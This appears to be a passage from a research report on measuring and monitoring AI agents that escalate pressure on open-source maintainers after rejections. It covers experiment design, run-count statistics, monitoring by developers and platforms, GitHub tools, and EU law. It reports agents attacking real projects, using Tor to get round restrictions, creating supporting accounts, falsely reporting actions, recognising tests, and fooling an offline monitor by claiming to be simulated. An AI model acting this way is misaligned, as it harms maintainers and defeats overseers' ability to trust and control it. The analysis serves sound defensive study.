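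Basta and colleagues told seven models to change an answer only if rechecking it, or evidence the model could verify, supported the change. The instruction mostly changed how readily the models gave in overall, and it improved discrimination in only one.

### What to record

The main measure is the highest pressure score between each rejection and the next. The researchers should also record how many rejections and steps come before the first act aimed at Dana herself, which is any act scored 4 or a direct attack or threat scored 5. After an explicit request to stop, they should count any contact with her, however polite, from any account or channel.

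These measurements should come from the simulator's logs, because agents' reports can be wrong. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only for a verified user. One model, Ministral 8B, reported changes it hadn't made. Five of the seven models never broke the verification rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. Asking an agent how it would treat a maintainer who refused is therefore a poor substitute for observing how it treats one.

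Attacks may be rare, so it helps to record milder steps too. Järviniemi and colleagues tracked five stages of an attack in their simulated hacking challenges, from investigating an outside project to trying to deliver malicious code. All eight models often investigated, but they differed greatly in how much further they went. For Dana's agent, the stages could be looking up her past work, drafting an article about her and publishing it. An unpublished draft puts no pressure on Dana, but it would take fewer runs to detect a rise in drafts after rejections than a rise in published attacks.

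Agents that give up can distort these measures, just as they distort average scores. In this invented example, each row counts only runs in which the agent is still pursuing the request and hasn't yet targeted Dana:

| Rejection | Runs still going | First act aimed at Dana | Share of runs still going | Share of all 100 runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 5% |
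| 3 | 25 | 5 | 20% | 10% |

The risk appears to rise tenfold between the first rejection and the third, but the 25 remaining runs may simply be the stubborn ones.

To help settle this, the researchers could branch each remaining run by saving its full state just before the third rejection and making two copies. Dana would refuse again in one copy and send a neutral reply in the other. The copies would have identical histories up to that point, so a consistent difference between them across many runs must come from the reply.

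Runs that end for technical reasons need to be counted separately. In the hacking challenges, Opus 4.8 often filled its context window, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that its attack rates might have been higher in longer runs.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose no agent attacks Dana in 300 runs. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no attacks would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

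p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true attack rate of about 1%. When no attacks occur in testing, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. At a 1% rate, an agent that receives 10,000 rejections a year could attack about 100 people.

| Runs with no attack | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
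| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small differences between models also mean little at this scale. In the hacking challenges, the attack rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. If each model had about 300 runs, 0.3% would be a single attempt. The upper confidence limit on the rate for one event in 300 runs is about 1.6%, so the two results are barely distinguishable.

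The formula assumes the runs are independent. Three hundred runs of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each contain less information than 300 different scenarios, because repeats of one scenario tend to turn out alike. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs contain about as much information as 55 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%. If no attacks happen, the researchers can't use them to estimate ρ, so they should prefer new scenarios to repeats.

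Showing that rejection increases attacks also takes many runs. If agents attack in 2% of control runs and 6% of runs with rejections, researchers need about 370 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The five factors in the table of settings have 72 possible combinations. Running each one 30 times takes 2,160 runs, with 1,080 for each memory setting, which is enough to detect a fairly small average effect of memory. But a combination with no attacks in its 30 runs could still have a true attack rate of nearly 10%. Comparing all 72 combinations with the control at the 5% level would also produce three or four false findings on average. The researchers should name the few comparisons that matter most before they see any results, as Singh and colleagues did.

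### Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) contains the closest existing example of branching from a saved history. Anthropic restarted the model from chosen points in the original record, sometimes after changing the text. Kumari reports the comparison between models in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, and Infobae reports the effects of the text changes.

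| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the attack, Mythos 5 | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack, three other models | Began it in 0–13% |
| Before the attack, Mythos 5 with a warning in its notes about harm to real people | Began it in 13% |
| During the attack, Mythos 5 | Abandoned it in 2% |
| During the attack, Mythos 5 with explicit evidence that the developers were real | Abandoned it in 5% |

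The drop from 83% to 13% is strong evidence that a warning before the attack mattered, because only the notes had changed. The increase from 2% to 5% is harder to interpret without knowing the number of replays. With 100 replays in each group, it could easily be chance, while with 1,000 it probably wouldn't be. In either case, Mythos 5 almost always carried on.

Infobae reports that after several steps of a strategy, the model's own progress notes led it to treat the approach as validated and made it resistant to later signs of harm, an effect Anthropic calls "momentum". If pressure on a maintainer works the same way, the timing of a refusal could matter as much as its wording. An experiment could test this by having Dana tell the agent to stop either before it has made a plan or after it has begun contacting her users.

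The 83% isn't comparable with the rate of unsanctioned actions in whole runs, because the replays started only after the model's permitted methods had failed and it had found a possible outside target.

The choice of starting point may also exaggerate the gap between models. The researchers replayed this record because Mythos 5 had attacked in it, and the other models had to continue from Mythos 5's notes. A fairer comparison would also replay records in which the other models behaved badly. Still, Mythos 5 had the highest rate across the 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built, so the choice of record probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

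The replays don't show how a refusal affects an agent, but the method would work well for Dana's case. Researchers could start from a record of an agent that had just received her second refusal and change only her reply.

### When a model recognises the test

AISI and Anthropic agree that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 but offer different possible explanations. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

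AISI's doubt rests on what the models wrote. During the hacking challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, much less often than the newer Anthropic models. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers, again well below the newer models' rate.

Both explanations could be true. Anthropic knows far more about how it trained the models, but it also has an interest in crediting the training. The falling attack rates alone can't settle the dispute, because better training and better recognition would both lower them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is due to review the transcripts, though a review of the original incident may not answer a question about newer models.

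Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't wouldn't settle the question either. A model may think about tests mainly when it is already considering something harmful, and it may recognise a test without writing that down. A better method would be to vary the clues at random, for example by giving half the agents a project with a believable history and the other half one with obviously invented names. If a newer model leaves Dana alone in the artificial project but attacks her in the believable one, much of its restraint comes from recognising the test.

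Six refusals in a row from one maintainer, on a project with no other activity, would look odd and could reveal to the agent that it is being tested. To make this less obvious, researchers could mix in ordinary tasks, most of which Dana, the maintainer, accepts, and have her refuse only once or twice in many of the runs.

An agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the measured escalation rate too low, but if it thinks the scenario is simulated and Dana is imaginary, it may see no reason to hold back, which makes the rate too high. In 24% of the hacking runs, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-6 Astra did this much more often, so AISI left it out of its replays of the incident.

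However, researchers shouldn't discard every attack by an agent that says Dana is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use.

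## Who can watch, and what should follow an alarm

Researchers who run a simulated project hold the complete record of what the agent did. Outside a test, the model developer, the operator, the platform and the recipient each hold part of it. The table shows what each can usually see when the agent's model runs on its developer's servers.

| | Model developer | Operator | Platform | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
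| Prompts and reasoning | Yes, while it keeps them | Prompts, but often only a summary of the reasoning | No | No |
| Memory | Only what the agent's software loads | Yes | No | No |
| Public actions | As commands from the model | Yes, in the agent's logs | Yes, on its own service | Whatever they come across |
| The agent's other accounts | If the agent uses them through the same model | Usually, though an agent can create some unasked | An estimate, on its own service | Mostly guesswork |
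| Other platforms | As commands from the model | Yes | No | Whatever reaches them |
| Earlier sessions | If it kept them and can connect them | If it kept the logs | Yes, on its own service | If they kept the messages |

The operator has the fullest view but often isn't looking. MJ Rathbun's operator claimed not to have read the attack on Shambaugh before it went out. Even AISI, an expert operator, found its agent's campaign only because the agent used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on GitHub. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that general security monitoring picked up the Tor use afterwards.

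The logs may have contained an earlier clue. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and The Record reports that this model appeared at one point to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. An operator could set an alarm for such refusals with very little effort.

Dana has no access to any logs, but she has a better view across platforms than GitHub does because the comments, the forum post and the e-mail all reach her. However, she can't prove that they came from the same sender.

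### The case for watching from the platform

A platform can see what an agent does on its service whatever model the agent uses, even an open model running on the operator's own computer, where no developer is watching. The platform also has the maintainer's replies, so it can distinguish a reminder sent after silence from one sent after a refusal. Its private data helps it link accounts, and it can compare an agent's conduct towards hundreds of maintainers, each of whom knows about only one dispute.

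A developer sees much less of an agent's behavior when the operator uses several models, as MJ Rathbun's did. Suppose an operator picks one of three developers' models at random for each message. The chance that a single developer handles all four follow-ups to Dana is 3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 4%. A developer that handled only the last follow-up might find the earlier refusals in the agent's notes, but only as the agent described them. GitHub can see the agent's comments regardless of which model wrote them.

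But GitHub can't see the two messages to Dana with the highest scores, the forum post and the e-mail, because they went through other services.

The gap was smaller in the Matplotlib case. The agent published its article elsewhere, but it also commented under the closed pull request, and Open Source For You reports that the comment ended "Your prejudice is hurting Matplotlib." There the agent was attacking Shambaugh's motives, so the comment would score 4 even if nobody followed the link. A platform could also have a monitor open the links that an agent posts after a refusal, but it can't do anything similar for private e-mail.

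A platform also can't see why an agent acted or what it plans to do next. The operator's logs might contain a draft article about Dana two days before the e-mail, but GitHub would have no warning.

GitHub also sells an agent, Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in them. That is a reason to want outsiders to check how often its monitoring works, though it doesn't mean GitHub would ignore abuse.

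### What developers' scans can find

In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The company had found three in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across those in August, while gathering records for METR, and found the fourth incident, from January.

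Anthropic then searched much more widely, in two stages:

1. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million and identified the same four incidents. It found no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence that a developer can search an enormous number of records if it applies a simple filter first, but weaker evidence about what the search missed. A method that catches only half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the scan.

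The same filter would not help much in finding pressure on maintainers. An agent that comments on GitHub is supposed to be on the internet, so the first stage would flag nearly everything. A better first stage might flag cases where the agent messages someone again after that person has refused. The transcripts also came from sources such as Anthropic's own evaluations and training environments. Searching customers' work for signs of pressure would raise much harder privacy questions.

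Anthropic argues that the safeguards on its released models would have added a layer of defence that these incidents lacked. It tested this on three of the four incidents with its cyber classifiers and two other monitors. One, the auto mode of the coding product Claude Code, checks each action before it happens, and the other reads transcripts offline afterwards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
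|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Would have flagged the incident, share not given |

The cyber classifiers did best, but their test was easy. The instructions described an offensive hacking exercise, so the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments). When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns.

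These tests did not cover the AISI case. The supportive comment from that agent's second account contains little that a cyber classifier could detect, and nothing in Dana's case involves hacking. So the results support relying on developers to catch cyberattacks, but provide very little evidence about whether developers would catch pressure.

The most surprising number in the table is the 1% of actions flagged by the offline monitor. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn in the abstract of their AISI study that invalid justifications could make monitoring more difficult.

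So a platform isn't always worse off without access to an agent's reasoning. An agent's long explanation of why Dana deserves criticism might persuade a monitor that reads it. But reasoning can also expose harm. Anthropic thinks the offline monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A developer could run its monitor with and without the reasoning, and investigate when the results differ.

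Developers can also change the model, which no other party can do. Anthropic built some training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. An agent that receives a firm refusal is in much the same position. Anthropic left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Nobody has shown that the same training makes an agent leave a maintainer alone, but it seems well worth trying.

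### Sharing reports

Each party has only part of the record, so they could share what they find. After the July incident, AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the model had contacted. AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert.

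This worked because the operator knew whose agents they were and wanted to help. In the Matplotlib case, Shambaugh had no operator to write to until one came forward anonymously. A more general system would have to work when the recipient makes the first report and nobody knows who runs the agent.

Dana could report the comments to GitHub, which could then contact the account's owner and, if it can tell which model is involved, the model's developer. The developer could search its logs for the exact text of a comment and find the customer whose agent wrote it, since a thirty-word comment is usually unique. It could then read the rest of the run, including the forum post and the e-mail. It needn't tell GitHub or Dana who the customer is, because it can warn or restrict that customer itself.

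This proposal has some serious weaknesses. It fails if the model ran privately or the agent's software changed the text before posting it. Someone could also file false reports to get a rival's agent cut off. A developer should therefore treat a report as a reason to check its own records, and should not punish anyone based on the report alone.

Sharing reports can also make one mistake look like several findings. If GitHub wrongly flags a comment and the developer restricts the customer because of that flag, a third party may mistake these for two independent alarms. Whoever sends a report should state what evidence it rests on, whether that evidence came from someone else, and any doubt about which accounts belong together.

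The speed of detection also matters. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a report that comes seven months late can't help a maintainer decide what to do about a merge this week.

### What GitHub and similar platforms offer

GitHub's terms of service have long allowed machine accounts, which a person sets up only for automated tasks. The person must accept the terms, provide a valid e-mail address and take responsibility for what the account does. The terms don't allow bots to register accounts for themselves. A human is therefore formally responsible for each machine account, but Dana can't tell who that is from an e-mail address.

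English Wikipedia is stricter. It generally requires approval for a bot's task before the bot starts editing, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task. Prior approval suits routine edits better than open-ended work, because nobody can approve in advance every conversation an agent might have.

GitHub's newest tools are mostly about volume. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a repository at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count. Pull requests from an AI agent count towards the user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

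| Tool | Status | Effect on an agent that Dana has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | Available | Stops that account from taking part in her repositories |
| Reporting abuse | Available | Asks GitHub's staff to look |
| Interaction limits | Available, but temporary | Keep some or all outsiders out for a while |
| Cap on open pull requests | Available since June 2026 | Limits how many requests it can have open at once |
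| Archiving pull requests | "Shipping soon" in June 2026 | Hides the request but keeps the record |
| Cap on open issues | In development in June 2026 | Would limit another way of reaching her |
| Automatic exemptions based on a contributor's record | Next on the list in June 2026 | Could exempt an agent whose earlier work she merged |
| Controls across repositories | Under exploration in June 2026 | Could catch an agent that approaches many projects |

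The cap counts only open pull requests, so when Dana refuses one by closing it, she makes room for another. Even with a cap of one, the agent could send her a new pull request after every refusal without exceeding the limit. The cap also doesn't restrict comments.

Two smaller changes make the existing tools easier to use across several projects. Since August, an organisation has been able to set the pull request cap for all its repositories from one page, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026). Owners can also switch off comments on commits (saved code changes) in all repositories at once, according to a GitHub feature list (2026).

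Archiving may help with detecting escalation because it lets maintainers put abusive pull requests out of sight without destroying the evidence. Mitchell (2026), in *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers*, reported in May that archiving hides a closed pull request from public view and keeps a moderation record. GitHub says it chose this over deletion partly because many maintainers want to keep the context. However, a maintainer at another project who is checking how the same agent behaved elsewhere might no longer be able to see the archived pull request.

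GitLab, a competing service, also takes abuse reports, and an organisation that runs its own copy of GitLab can block accounts itself. GitHub's June plans don't include scoring an agent's messages over time or warning a maintainer that pressure is rising. The controls across repositories come closest, but they are aimed at people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects at once, so a single agent that concentrates on Dana would probably not trigger them.

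### Choosing a response

An alarm is only an estimate, so the response should depend on how likely the alarm is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right. Let B be the harm that a response prevents if it is right, and C the harm to a fair contributor if it is wrong. The response is better than doing nothing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

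p > C / (B + C)

The values below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Response | Harm prevented if right (B) | Harm if wrong (C) | Worth doing when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the operator | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| One-week wait before further contact | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Limit of one more message to the project | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| Suspension of the account | 50 | 200 | 80% |

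In the earlier example of a running score followed by a full reading, between 10% and 37% of the alarms were correct. That accuracy would justify a notice, and perhaps a waiting period or a contact limit, but never a suspension.

The thresholds fall as the potential harm becomes more serious. If the agent has threatened to publish Dana's home address, suspending it might prevent 800 units of harm instead of 50, so the threshold for suspension falls from 80% to 20%. Even then, a platform can usually do something less drastic first, such as holding the message for an hour while a person reads it.

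A notice puts little burden on a fair contributor, who can ignore it. Whoever sends it should quote the refusal, list the messages that followed and ask the operator to check the agent's instructions. The notice has to reach a human. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts, and an agent that reads its own mailbox may treat a warning as another refusal to work around. A platform could pause the agent's contact with that project until a person replies, although it would have trouble proving that a person wrote the reply.

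When auto mode blocked an action in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real target. The tests covered a limited number of replays, and a program, rather than a maintainer, stopped the agents. Still, how an agent responds to a warning is useful evidence that a platform should consider before choosing its next step.

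A waiting period suits a dispute that is escalating quickly, because it gives the operator time to notice. It has little effect on an agent that already writes only once a week. That agent needs a contact limit. A contact limit also suits an alarm for cumulative pressure, because no single message may be bad enough to punish. The limit should still allow a message that addresses the stated reason for the refusal.

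A platform needs human review to raise its confidence from 37% to a level that justifies a suspension. The reviewer should see the complete history, the refusals and any doubts about which accounts belong together. Auto mode has a simple version of this step. After three denials in a row, it asks the user whether to approve the action.

Reviewers can also dismiss real alarms by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes people dismissing automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so some of those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. People who see mostly false alarms may get used to dismissing alarms. A second reviewer could check a random sample of dismissed alarms to find out how often the dismissals were wrong.

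Suspension makes sense when a reviewer has confirmed a threat, a public attack or fabricated support, or when milder steps have failed. But if GitHub suspends the agent's account, the agent can still e-mail Dana, and GitHub can no longer see what it is doing. Only the operator can stop the agent on every channel at once. The model's developer can cut off access, but that may also stop the operator's unrelated work, and the operator can switch to another model.

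### Appeals, and the work of reporting

The operator should be able to challenge the facts as well as the penalty. "That e-mail wasn't from my agent" is a different complaint from "my agent was right to ask again," and the first could remove the basis for the alarm. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal. Even if a successful appeal over a one-week wait takes three weeks, the platform should correct the record, because the alarm could count against the operator next time.

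An agent can write appeals as easily as pull requests, so a reasonable limit is one appeal per decision, from a named person. The appeal should go to the platform's staff, not to Dana, so that the agent doesn't gain another way to ask her to change her mind.

Reporting also takes work. To describe everything that happened to her, Dana would have to report the comments to GitHub, deal with the forum post herself and complain to an e-mail provider, attaching copies of the other messages each time. A good reporting tool would automatically attach everything the agent posted on that service and let her add messages from elsewhere as evidence. It should also keep her report confidential, because an agent that writes articles about maintainers could write one about her report.

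An even simpler tool would be a button that records a refusal as final. The platform could then block further contact from that account about the request without judging anyone's tone. It would still have to estimate which other accounts belong to the same agent.

Platforms can't depend on reports alone. A maintainer who gives in has little reason to complain, and one who believes an invented supporter is real doesn't know there is anything to report. In the AISI case, the first public warning about the pull request came from Demir, who had no role in the project. These are good reasons to monitor without waiting for a complaint, and to tell recipients what the monitoring finds.

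### How long to keep the history

Slow campaigns are a reason to keep records for a long time. The messages that pushed Lasse Collin to share control of xz came over about two months, and the backdoor followed almost two years later. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcript. But a long record of every contributor's refusals and arguments can also be used to surveil them, and most will have done nothing wrong.

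CUSUM partly solves this problem, because a platform could keep the running total and delete its monitoring copies of messages from before the last reset to zero. The platform would still need to keep earlier refusals, because the scorer has to read them, and the full text of everything since the reset, so that a person can check an alarm. Deleting the rest would considerably shorten the files on most contributors.

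The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people, has similar implications. An agent isn't a person, but its account can reveal its operator, and the history also contains Dana's replies. An organisation that keeps such a history needs a legal basis, most likely its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, which it must weigh against the interests of the people in the record. It must collect no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and delete it once it's no longer needed for that purpose, though the regulation sets no fixed period.

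The regulation gives stronger protection to health information, except for facts that people have clearly made public themselves. A monitor can easily end up storing health information, as it would if it saved the messages about Collin's mental health.

People can ask for a copy of the data about them and have mistakes corrected. An operator could use this right to see why a platform flagged an agent. But the copy must not harm other people's rights, so the platform would have grounds to leave out Dana's confidential report.

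The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A week-long ban on commenting on one project probably doesn't qualify, but losing an account that someone needs for work might. This is another reason to have a person review every suspension.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how online services handle users' content, doesn't require platforms to monitor everything their users post. Platforms also don't lose their legal protection under the DSA merely because they voluntarily look for illegal content. A platform may therefore watch for escalation but generally has no duty to.

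A hosting service must let people report illegal content. If it removes content or suspends an account, even if the user broke only the service's own rules, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons and disclose whether it used automated tools. If an alarm depends on four messages and an uncertain link between two accounts, "Our system detected abusive behaviour" would be a poor explanation because it leaves out both the messages and the uncertainty.

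Online platforms, apart from small companies, must also give users access to a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise it, and software alone can't decide complaints. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. These rights belong to the person or company behind the account, so an operator using them may have to give up some anonymity.

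The Act also sets out a graded response. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable time. They must consider the number of such posts, their share of the user's activity, their seriousness and, if possible, the user's intent. They must do the same to people who frequently file clearly unfounded reports, which offers some protection against false complaints about a rival's agent.

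Most of the pressure on Dana doesn't meet that standard, because it isn't illegal to ask a question three times or to send an e-mail about an article. GitHub would have to rely on its own terms of service, which it must apply with due regard to users' rights, including free expression. The forum's host may be small enough to be exempt from the duty to run a complaints system. E-mail generally isn't an online platform under the Act, so the Act's rules on complaints and repeat offenders wouldn't cover the message on day 10.
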